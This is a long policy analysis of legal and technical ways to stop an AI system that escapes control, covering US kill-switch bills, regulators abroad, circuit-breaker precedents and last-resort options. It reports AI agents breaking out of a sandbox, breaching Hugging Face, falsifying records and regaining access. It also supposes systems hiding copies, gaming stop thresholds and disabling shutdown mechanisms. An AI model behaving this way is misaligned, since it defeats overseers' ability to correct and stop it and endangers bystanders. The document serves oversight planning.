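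This answer is more convincing for individuals than for companies. A pilot who reports an error has good reason to want the problem fixed, since the next crash could kill them. A company might file reports to limit its penalties and carry on as before. It therefore seems better to fully protect engineers from discipline when they report honest mistakes, but only reduce the company's fine when it reports promptly. The company would still have to compensate anyone its agent harmed.

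## Choosing the national authority and its powers

A developer can send a good first notice within the hour and still get no help, because the ministry that receives it may have no power to act and nobody awake who understands the message. Whichever office a government chooses, it needs five things:

1. legal power to give an order that a company must obey at once
2. staff who can read an agent's logs and tell whether the developer's account is plausible
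3. a watch at all hours, including 3 a.m. on a Sunday
4. a deputy with the same powers when the holder is unreachable
5. someone who can overrule the office quickly enough to limit the damage from a bad order

Legislators argue mostly about the office's power and who can overrule it. The other three are cheaper and less controversial, but an office that lacks them will act late, however strong its powers.

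### The order of 12 June

The US government has already caused one company to take its best models offline, without using a law written for AI. According to the Miami Herald, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, and two of its newest models were unavailable within hours. The letter told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off both models for all its customers to be sure of complying.

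Anthropic understood that officials had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, though it said the letter gave no specifics. The case was not a loss-of-control incident, but it shows that a cabinet secretary can get a frontier model switched off in an evening if the company cooperates.

The legal basis was much weaker. Export-control law governs transfers of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls its use to restrict mere access to a model unprecedented. The law is also poorly suited to a runaway agent, because it restricts who may use a model. If an agent escaped from a research cluster that only American staff used, an order about foreign nationals might not apply.

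The order did worst on the last of the five tests, because a company can hardly contest reasons it has never seen. Just Security, an online law journal, said it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, and urged the department to publish a description of the threat and the steps that would remove it. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the result a de facto licensing regime and concluded that federal legislation was urgently needed.

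### Four designs in Congress

By then several people in Washington were drafting such legislation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026, H.R. 9917) would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security, while the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give it to the Department of Commerce. Anthropic has also drafted a bill, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, which cites Politico. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, covered in News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), would require developers to install a kill switch but let them decide when to use it.

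| Proposal | Who decides | What must be true first | How the company can contest it | Status on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred | Petition to the Secretary, or a federal appeals court | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Fast administrative hearing, then the courts | One sponsor is rewriting it |
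| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, when Commerce asks | Risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | In court, before any order | A proposal the company is lobbying for |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Left to the developer | Not needed | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September |

H.R. 9917 would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would cover a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have to report covered incidents within 15 days.

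Covered incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or costs $100 million. They also include "loss-of-control scenarios", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an incident has occurred, the department can order a proportionate response, from slowing the system to shutting it down completely. The developer carries out the order itself, and the department gets no direct access to the developer's servers, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. The developer must then confirm that it has complied, and officials must check.

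The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, for defying an emergency order. This would frighten a small developer, but the fine alone might not persuade the largest companies. A developer that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from one model would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines. However, the government could also go to court, and few executives would openly defy an emergency order.

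The FRONTIER Act has a lower maximum fine, $10 million per violation per day, but makes wilful violations a crime. Its emergency powers are also more carefully limited. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, which amounts to a stand-down test. H.R. 9917 sets no expiry date for its orders and requires no stand-down test.

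The FRONTIER Act's main weakness is that officials would learn of incidents for which they could not issue an emergency order. Developers would report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if it did no harm. An emergency order, however, requires a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This threshold may be less strict than it sounds, because an "imminent" catastrophic risk includes one that is merely "present". The Secretary could argue that a risk is present even if the harm is years away, and the developer would dispute this. Officers need to settle that question before an incident.

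The bill's staffing provisions are also thin. It creates an Under Secretary for AI Security to receive incident reports, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that it gives the post little support. The paper also points out that the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold for coverage but not lower it, so a model below the threshold would stay outside the law even if it were as dangerous as the models covered.

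Anthropic's draft would have a judge decide whether to stop a release. An independent evaluator who sees an imminent danger has 72 hours to tell Commerce, which then takes the evidence to a federal court in Washington. No other agency could stop a release. Anthropic has obvious interests here, though they do not all favor the same outcome. According to Quartz (2026), it published the framework behind the draft on 10 June, asking Congress for legal authority to block dangerous deployments. Commerce sent its letter two days later.

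Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). They also considered giving federal courts a role when the government wanted to block a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would override state AI laws. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays, at second hand, one account that Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

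None of this had become law by 1 December, and bills that do not pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced. H.R. 9917's sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants a vote before then. He will join the House Democratic leadership in January (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), so the idea will probably return if this bill fails. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to keep stricter state laws and that her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

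The new Congress could pass both bills, but as written they would conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Homeland Security could argue that it was acting on an incident that had already occurred, and the developer would have legal grounds to ignore one department or the other.

### Would H.R. 9917 have covered the Hugging Face breach?

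Lieu and his co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced H.R. 9917 two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but the bill might not cover it. The bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. Broadband Breakfast also points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders, and OpenAI had not released the model.

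The unreleased model is probably the smaller problem. OpenAI would very likely be a covered company because it sells other models. The duty to keep a stop mechanism would then apply to "a covered technology of such covered entity", and the definition of that technology depends on the cost of computing power, not on whether the model has been released. A government lawyer could reasonably argue that the definition includes a model still in the laboratory.

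The exclusion for testing is harder to get around. Its purpose is sensible, since testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and nobody wants a federal report each time they succeed. The government could argue that the test ended when the system left the sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI could reply that the bill sets no such limit on "other structured testing". Congress could settle this by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a system affects a machine, account or person outside the test.

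Even with that sentence, an order would have come too late to stop the attack, which ended before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The bill would have been more useful afterwards. A federal inspector with a duty to check compliance might have been quicker to find the version of the model that OpenAI's staff overlooked when they first reported that work had stopped.

The FRONTIER Act handles reporting better, because its exclusion for tests applies only to a model that deceives its developer, not to loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary by a self-described non-lawyer, takes this to mean that any sandbox escape would trigger a report. That seems right, but the commerce secretary might still have lacked grounds for an order, because the breach caused far less than $1 billion in damage and the wider risk was hard to judge at the time.

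Both bills have a larger gap at Level 4, where the developer cannot stop the system and an order to the developer achieves little. H.R. 9917 directs orders to "the covered entity at issue", and the FRONTIER Act directs them to frontier developers. A company that only rents out servers is neither, so if copies of a model were running on its machines, the government would have to ask for its cooperation or find another law to use. A national authority needs the power to make a cloud company preserve the data on particular machines and then turn them off. Most large cloud companies would probably cooperate without an order, so the power matters chiefly for a small firm that does not respond or wants legal protection against its customer.

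### Which part of the US government?

Homeland Security's main strength is CISA, the cyber defence agency, which already runs a round-the-clock operations centre and knows how to help a company during an intrusion. Commerce has in-house AI safety researchers, who can better judge whether a model is behaving deceptively. Either department would need the other's expertise, but adding a few researchers to CISA's night shift is easier than building a national operations centre around a research group. On staffing alone, Homeland Security is therefore the better choice to monitor for incidents, though either department could hold the power to issue orders.

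The choice of authority also depends on the type of incident. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines the federal government's readiness for three scenarios: an AI system escapes control, a foreign actor steals a model, and users bypass a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The FBI would naturally lead the response to a theft, and health officials would have to help respond to biological weapons, but no existing agency is as obvious a choice to handle an escaped system.

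The White House's Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, according to California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models*. Officials who have tested a model will understand an incident involving it sooner, which helps with the staffing test. But participation is voluntary, and the review happens before release, so it gives nobody a way to stop a system that is already running.

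Gizmodo reported that in October 2026 President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". An office close to the president can get departments to respond, but it cannot create new legal powers over private companies. Clayton would have to work through powers Congress has already granted, such as the export controls that Commerce used in June. His intelligence role also makes him an awkward recipient of routine safety reports, because companies may wonder where else the information will go.

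The 2016 presidential directive that came with the six-level severity scale divides the United States' response to cyberattacks among three lead agencies. The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, leads *threat response*, which means investigating and disrupting the attackers. Homeland Security leads *asset response*, which means helping the victims. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads *intelligence support*, such as working out what the attackers might do next. For a significant incident, the three form a coordination group.

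The division works reasonably well when the attacker and the victim are different parties. In an AI incident, the company that caused the harm is often also the one that needs help, holds the evidence and has the best chance of stopping the system. The FBI would approach that company as a possible suspect, while CISA would promise to keep what it learned confidential. With a lawyer present, the company's engineers may tell either agency very little.

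The split also leaves none of the three leads responsible for deciding that a system must stop and making sure that it does. The three agencies could keep their roles if the plan added a *containment lead*, whose decision on stopping the system would prevail when the others disagreed. For example, the FBI might want to leave an agent running to learn where it goes, and the containment lead would need the power to refuse.

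### Brussels, London and Beijing

The European Commission has had the clearest powers of any Western authority since 2 August 2026, when it became able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and request that a developer reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act calls these requests, a developer that refuses one risks a fine based on its turnover.

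These powers suit a regulator better than an emergency service. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, and that evaluation may take weeks. Recalling a model takes it off the market but does not clearly stop the developer from running it internally. The Act gives these powers to the Commission as an institution, acting through its AI Office. It does not name an official who can use them at night or require staff to be on duty around the clock.

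The United Kingdom has the opposite problem. Its AI Security Institute has some of the best technical staff of any government but cannot order a company to do anything. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which would be the natural lead department. In a serious incident, ministers would meet in COBR, the government's crisis committee, which can bring departments together within hours but has no legal powers of its own.

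The government's last resort is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets it make emergency regulations without waiting for Parliament. These could probably include an order to switch off a data centre. But the emergency has to threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or involve war or terrorism that threatens security. The regulation must also be needed urgently, and existing law must be inadequate. Forty idle copies of a model would be very unlikely to qualify. The government did not use the Act even for the 2020 pandemic, when Parliament passed a separate law instead. An official who hopes to use the Act in the first hours of an AI incident should have a draft regulation ready and know which minister will sign it.

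China places AI security incidents in the same national emergency system as natural disasters. Reports of an AI emergency would go to existing duty offices and follow a known route from local government to the State Council, the country's cabinet. Officials can also give orders to companies without much legal argument. However, the system lacks an independent court or legislature that could overrule a bad order, so higher officials would have to correct any mistakes. Local officials may also hesitate to report an incident that makes them look careless.

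The table gives rough judgements on the five tests. The American entries assume that Congress passes the bill concerned.

| Candidate | Power to order | Technical staff | Watch | Deputy | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security (H.R. 9917) | Over developers, after an incident | Strong on cyberattacks, weaker on models | Yes, through CISA | Ordinary succession | A federal appeals court |
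| Commerce (FRONTIER Act) | Over developers, if the risk is catastrophic | Strong on models | Would need to build one | Ordinary succession | A hearing, then federal courts |
| European Commission | Over models on the EU market | Growing, in the AI Office | The Act requires none | The Act names none | The EU's Court of Justice |
| UK lead department | None, short of emergency regulations | Strong | For national crises in general | Another minister | Parliament and the courts |
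| Chinese authorities | Broad | Hard to judge from outside | Yes | Within the official hierarchy | Higher officials only |

None of them passes every test. "Ordinary succession" usually covers an official who has died, resigned or become unable to serve, but it is much less useful when the official is asleep with the phone off. The plan should let the deputy act after a fixed time without an answer, perhaps 20 minutes.

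### One signature or several

To issue an order under H.R. 9917, the Secretary of Homeland Security acts through the director of CISA and consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Suppose that a duty officer can reach each of these four people within half an hour on 80% of nights, and that their absences are unrelated. The officer would reach all four on only about 41% of nights (0.8⁴). If the plan instead let a named official or either of two deputies sign, the officer would, under the same assumptions, reach someone who could sign on about 99% of nights.

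A committee can be less likely than a single official to order a shutdown by mistake. Suppose each of three officials would wrongly order a shutdown in one false alarm out of ten. If they judged independently and voted, the majority would be wrong in only about 3% of false alarms. But they would probably all read the same briefing and make the same mistake. Committee members also find it easier to wait, since none of them is individually responsible for the delay.

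A single official is the better choice for ordering reversible measures, such as suspending an agent or disconnecting a few servers. Advisers can join the call, but the order should not wait for them. For a long or wide shutdown, such as one that would take a model away from millions of users for weeks, a second signature from another department is worth an hour's delay, because a mistake could be very expensive and the official who made the first decision will find it hard to admit one.

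### A judge before or after

Anthropic's draft would require a judge to approve every order. US federal courts can already grant a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if delay would cause irreparable harm, so a court with a judge on call might decide within hours. Preparing the case takes longer, because the evaluator has up to 72 hours to report and Commerce then has to turn the logs into evidence that someone without technical training can assess. An attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face could do most of its damage before the hearing.

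Much of the disagreement goes away once planners separate two situations that the proposals tend to combine. When the government wants to block the release of a finished model, the developer still has the model, a week's delay does fairly little harm, and a judge can hear both sides before any order is issued. When an agent is already loose, each hour matters, so the government has to issue the order before the hearing.

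Later review protects a company only if it comes quickly. Under H.R. 9917, a developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the request counts as refused if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The developer can then go to an appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, and neither the petition nor the appeal automatically suspends the order. A startup could run out of money while it waited. The FRONTIER Act is fairer in one important respect, because the Secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing.

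A reasonable compromise would let the official's order take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless a judge extended it. The government would have to prepare its evidence during the emergency, when it may be short of people, and some orders would lapse because the evidence was not ready. That risk seems acceptable, because if officials cannot explain after three days why a system should stay off, the case for keeping it off is probably weak. They can also issue a new order if they learn more.

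### The case against a shutdown power

Critics worry most about abuse, and they have recent examples. In February the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and on 26 March the company won a preliminary victory in court, according to Faegre Drinker's *National policy framework for artificial intelligence and other developments*. Some observers saw the June order as part of the same dispute, though Commerce may have had sound reasons for it. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists a letter from 27 House Democrats who fear that Homeland Security's technology contracts enable a much broader surveillance apparatus. Some of those members may be reluctant to give the department power over AI companies as well.

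The best reply is that a government without a specific shutdown law can still force a shutdown, as happened in June, and faces fewer limits when it does. A law requiring written reasons, an expiry date and a hearing would have given Anthropic more protection than it had. This does not address the concern that officials would ignore the limits, but that concern applies equally to the existing export controls.

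Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the power would be much use. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says it is "very unlikely" that the government could use such a bill to solve cyber intrusions immediately. The events of July partly support him, since OpenAI and Hugging Face stopped the attack and finished the clean-up without a federal order. But both companies wanted the attack to end. An order is meant for cases where a developer disputes the evidence or does not want to lose a valuable run, and we can infer little from the summer's incidents about how often that will happen.

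Thierer also predicts a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the official requirement and stop there instead of competing on safety. Any fixed rule carries this risk. However, the low scores in Stelling and colleagues' 2025 assessment suggest that competition had not already produced high standards, which makes the risk less worrying.

The economic objection is harder to answer. Senator Rand Paul, who blocked Kennedy's bill, asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that checks prescriptions. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about businesses that depend on a model the government turns off. H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and gradual steps such as moving a service to an earlier version of the model. But an earlier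 version may share the fault, and in June every customer lost both models within hours. An authority could reduce the harm by keeping a list of hospitals, utilities and other users who need warning or a substitute before a shutdown. Without such a list, an official would have to delay the shutdown or risk cutting off a hospital.

The strongest obstacle is political. On 14 September Trump said that existing authorities were adequate, which Reuters took to suggest that he would not sign a bill with new rules. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he also called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". His administration had used a drastic power over AI three months earlier, so he seems to object more to Congress setting the terms than to government intervention.

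The Democrats who take over Congress in January could pass a bill without the president's support but could not easily override a veto. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, the two-thirds needed for an override would be 290 votes in the House, about 31 more than they would have, and 67 in the Senate, about 11 more.

Until that changes, an American escalation plan has to rely largely on consent. Developers could sign agreements that name the official they will obey, the systems covered and how many hours they will keep a system off while the evidence is in dispute. Cloud companies could write a similar right to suspend machines into their customers' contracts. Such agreements would bind only the companies that sign them, and a developer that later disagreed might break the contract and argue about damages. Even so, the duty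 officer would know whom to call, and the company would already have agreed to act.

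## Matching response measures to levels

Once an officer has declared a level, someone has to choose a response. The table lists the main measures from least to most disruptive. Speeds are measured from when the order is given. The levels come from the illustrative ladder, and both the speeds and the levels are rough judgements.

| Measure | Who can carry it out | Speed | Cost to bystanders | Can people undo it? | Level |
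|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | The developer | Minutes | Some loss of privacy for users | Yes | 1 and above |
| Stopping a run | The developer | Minutes | Usually none | Yes, from the last saved state | 2 and above |
| Withdrawing access and credentials | The developer and whoever issued the credentials | Minutes to hours | Other programs that share the credentials fail | Yes, by issuing new ones | 2 and above |
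| Suspending a model | The developer | About an hour | Every customer loses the service | Yes, though customers have lost the time | 3 and above, if other instances may share the fault |
| Cutting off computing capacity | A cloud company | Minutes for one machine, hours for a cluster | Other customers on the same machines lose service | Mostly, but unsaved data is gone | 4 and above |
| Isolating networks | Network operators | Hours | Payments, phones and remote work may fail | Yes, slowly | 4 for one site, 5 for a region |
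| Shutting infrastructure such as power | Grid operators, on a government's order | Hours | People may die | The power comes back, the dead do not | 5, as a last resort |

The officer should pick the least disruptive measure that would work, which may be a single phone call even at Level 4. Gruetzemacher proposes using highly disruptive measures once the incident's damage is about as large as the damage the measures would cause. Officials who counted only damage already done would act too late against a system that spreads quietly, so the rule works better when applied to the damage they expect if they do nothing.

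Cheap measures often work only in combination. In July, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within days of losing their credentials.

### Automatic stops and authorised steps

Gruetzemacher thinks accidents and hostile systems need different responses. In an accidental loss of control, no system is trying to escape. For example, AI systems that buy electricity might react to one another faster than people can follow, until they drain the supply. Breaking the link between them ends the problem, so he recommends automatic stops that take effect at a preset limit and are quick to reset.

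In an *adversarial* case, the system works against the response, so an automatic stop that soon resets would only delay it. Gruetzemacher therefore wants deliberate steps of increasing severity, each authorised by more senior people than the last and kept in force until checks confirm that the threat is gone. He adds that automatic stops are politically easy to adopt because markets, reactors and power grids already have them, while the harsher steps against an adversary need authorisation at the level of national security.

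Responders may not know which kind of incident they have. The Hugging Face breach had features of both. Hundreds of agents coordinated in a way nobody had planned, which sounds like an accident, but they also broke out of a sandbox and falsified records. In a RAND exercise about a global cyberattack, the designers waited until about a week into the game to tell participants that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Participants came to see attribution as a key need, according to RAND's *Infinite Potential*. The designers chose that delay, so it is not evidence of how long attribution takes, but a response plan that needs the answer on the first night is fragile. Gruetzemacher concedes that a way to recognise the difference is "very important but not introduced" in his framework.

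His distinction between accidents and adversaries is still useful if planners separate how a measure starts from how it ends. The decision to start can depend on how disruptive the measure is. Whatever the cause, a machine can suspend one agent, because that disrupts little and is reversible, but a human needs to decide whether to cut a city's power. Once a measure is in place, responders should assume an adversary until somebody has evidence of an accident. If they are wrong, they lose some working time. If they wrongly assumed an accident, a hostile system would come back online automatically.

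Gradual steps also give an adversary warning. An agent that loses one password may infer that people are looking for it and use the next hour to hide. Gruetzemacher takes his escalation ladder from nuclear strategy, where small steps were meant to signal resolve and leave the other side a way out. He says its purpose here is mostly to keep the response proportionate and properly authorised. That makes sense for the most disruptive measures. For the less disruptive ones, it seems better to prepare several and apply them at the same moment, after saving the logs.

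### The stock-market precedent

US stock exchanges have had automatic stops on trading since 1988, the year after a severe crash. The current rules compare the S&P 500 share index with its previous closing value every second. Before 3:25 p.m., falls of 7% and 13% each stop trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

The 7% stop took effect on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The exchanges reviewed these halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). All of the more than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading on time, even on 16 March, when the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where contracts based on the index are traded, had to halt trading by hand. Its staff were already on a conference call when the index reached the threshold, but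 they still took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts traded. A duty officer for AI incidents would rarely do as well, since the exchange's staff were awake, had advance warning and had nothing to decide.

It is less clear whether the halts calmed the market. The working group thought they appeared to. The SEC, the US market regulator, called the evidence inconclusive but saw no sign of harm in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the order that made the rules permanent. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was little earlier trading to compare with, and prices normally swing less as the morning goes on. The index also fell further after every halt, though its fall never reached 13%.

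A known threshold can also change behaviour near it. Traders who fear that a halt will trap them may rush to sell first and so trigger it, which economists call the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) modelled a market with and without a halt. In the market with a halt, prices swung much more as they neared the threshold, which made a halt more likely. The paper's analysis of market data supported the model.

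Some of the worst experience with market-wide trading halts comes from China. The halts on 4 and 7 January 2016 failed to steady prices and added to the volatility, according to *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of stocks that hit their individual price ceilings during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of those ceilings grew six-fold when the index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold.

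WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that in March 2020 traders instead tended to hold back just before the halts. WFE has an interest in that result, but the SEC also kept the 7% threshold after considering a proposal, based on the Chinese experience, to raise it to 10%. The effect probably depends on who is trading and how much they fear being unable to trade. Individual investors dominate the Chinese market, which may explain part of the difference.

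An AI system that knows the limits that trigger a stop might stay just below them, or hurry to copy itself elsewhere before a stop it expects. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, finds that tying a trading halt to volatility instead of a set price reduces the side effects. A developer could similarly rely on several signals, and publish the kinds of behaviour that trigger a stop while keeping the exact thresholds from its models.

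Thresholds also go out of date. The first US rules stopped stock trading when the Dow Jones index of share prices fell 250 points, which was a 12% drop in 1988. By July 1996 shares had risen so much that 250 points was only about 4.5%. Regulators raised the limit to 350 points, but when it stopped trading in October 1997, the fall was again about 4.5%, which the industry thought too small to justify a halt. The rules then changed to percentages.

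A fixed limit for AI agents, such as "100 outside connections a minute", would also become outdated as agents get faster. A limit set as a multiple of normal activity would last longer, provided that somebody checks periodically that normal activity is still harmless.

The comparison has one large limit. An exchange can stop trading because the trading happens on its own system. A developer can likewise stop an agent on the developer's own machines, but a copy running elsewhere will stop automatically only if its new host also has an automatic stop.

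### The time budget

A measure is useful only if responders finish it before the incident becomes irreversible:

detection + verification + decision + execution < time until the harm is irreversible

Gruetzemacher describes a short *self-exfiltration window*, in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on machines that people can identify. Suppose this window lasts 12 hours, after which the system has hidden too many copies for anyone to find them all. Suppose also that detection takes 4 hours and verification takes 2, which leaves 6 hours for everything else. These figures and the ones below are invented, and the totals below include the 6 hours spent on detection and verification.

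| Measure | Hours to decide from scratch | Hours to decide if authorised in advance | Hours to carry out | Total from scratch | Total if authorised in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Withdraw credentials | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Suspend the model | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 7.5 |
| Cut off computing capacity at a cloud company | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 17 | 7.5 |
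| Isolate a network | 24 | 1 | 4 | 34 | 11 |
| Cut power to a region | 48 | 2 | 6 | 60 | 14 |

The developer can decide on the first two measures during the incident. Suspending the model fits the available time with only an hour to spare, which one unanswered phone call could use up. Cutting off computing capacity and isolating a network come far too late unless officials have authorised them in advance. Measures authorised in advance need not be automatic. A named official can still check that the agreed conditions hold, without having to settle then whether the law allows the order or who pays for the damage. Cutting regional power comes too late in both columns, so it could help only in a slower incident or one detected sooner.

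Real responders may need more than the three hours the table allows for verifying an alert and deciding to stop a run. On 19 July, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to get from the alert to the first stops.

Some of the steps can overlap. The stock exchanges opened their conference call before the index reached 7%, and a developer could warn its cloud company as soon as verification begins. Reversible measures can also start on suspicion, which avoids the two-hour wait for verification.

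If the window lasted only three hours, every measure in the table would fail, because detection alone takes four. An automatic monitor that spotted a forbidden connection in five minutes and suspended the agent a minute later would still be in time. This is a strong reason to use automatic stops against adversaries as well as accidents, at least for measures that cause little disruption. Gruetzemacher partly agrees, accepting automatic stops with extreme thresholds where a loss of control has already damaged people's ability to respond.

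During a real incident, nobody will know how long the window is. Planners should therefore prepare for a fast case, since a plan built around the average would be too slow about half the time.

### Last-resort options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three options that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice against a hostile system that had already spread around the world. It assumes an imminent, catastrophic threat, because nothing less could justify the damage the options would cause.

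In an **electromagnetic pulse** attack, the United States would explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to induce damaging voltages in electronics below. Vermeer doubts that this would reliably destroy the right machines. A metal-sided building without windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, and data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. The pulses could also cripple the power grids that people need to respond. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

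**A global internet shutdown.** Vermeer considers three ways to attempt it:

- The largest network companies could withdraw the *routes* that tell data where to go. This might make most of the internet unreachable, but many of the companies are outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change.
- Officials could shut down the *root servers*, which underpin the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and a capable system could use the numerical addresses directly.
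- Workers could disconnect the physical exchange points and undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would still carry some.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system. People would then have to find and remove it without the internet, while hospitals, banks and traffic systems were failing. On the time budget above, detection and verification take 6 hours before anyone can order a root-server shutdown, so it would take full effect at least 18 hours after the window had closed.

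**AI against AI.** One proposed tool, *digital vermin*, would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the hostile system needs. Another, a *hunter/killer*, would seek out the system and delete it. Vermeer finds these tools relatively more promising than the other options but highly speculative. A hunter/killer that people can control might be too constrained to win, but removing its constraints could make it a second problem. Its operators could give it whole data centres, though, while the hostile system would have to steal its computing power. Gruetzemacher, a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper, would use such tools to clean up after containment, because they do not immediately cut off the network or power.

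Vermeer's conclusions cover only measures that have global reach and that one country could take alone. He deliberately leaves out local measures, but says that cutting power to a group of data centres would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse where officials can identify specific targets. Planning for many local cuts therefore seems a better use of effort than preparing a single enormous cut.

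Gruetzemacher suggests that there may need to be protocols under which the people in charge of infrastructure shut it down by default if nobody can reach them. This is dangerous, because a storm or an ordinary cyberattack can also cut communications. He also says, more plausibly, that an automatic stop should leave a system disconnected if the stop itself is compromised. That is a good default for an experimental agent, but it would be terrible if applied to a hospital's electricity.

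### Why one off switch is not enough

A universal "kill switch" would be one button that stops a dangerous AI system everywhere. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security calls such a switch "near impossible to implement today" and compares it to shutting down the internet.

The first problem with shutting down a model is that copies can run in many places. Gruetzemacher warns that cutting off data centres works only if the system depends on machines that authorities can control, and a sophisticated adversary may have moved to home computers and phones. The second problem is that customers build models into other services, so switching a model off may stop software whose users do not know it relies on that model. Open-weight models are even harder to shut down, because anyone with a saved copy can restart one. An agent might also disable the shutdown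 mechanism.

These are good arguments against relying on one switch, but they don't rule out partial stops. Some of the most useful ones are ordinary security practice. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert suggests giving each group of agents its own identity, so a company can revoke one group's access without affecting the rest. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular recommends sending agents' requests through a gateway that monitors for spikes, unusually large downloads or repeated refusals. Both men work for security companies, but neither technique requires new technology.

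A gateway is also software that an agent can attack. OpenAI's agents got out through an internal service they had permission to use. The gateway therefore needs its own monitoring, run from a machine the agents cannot reach.

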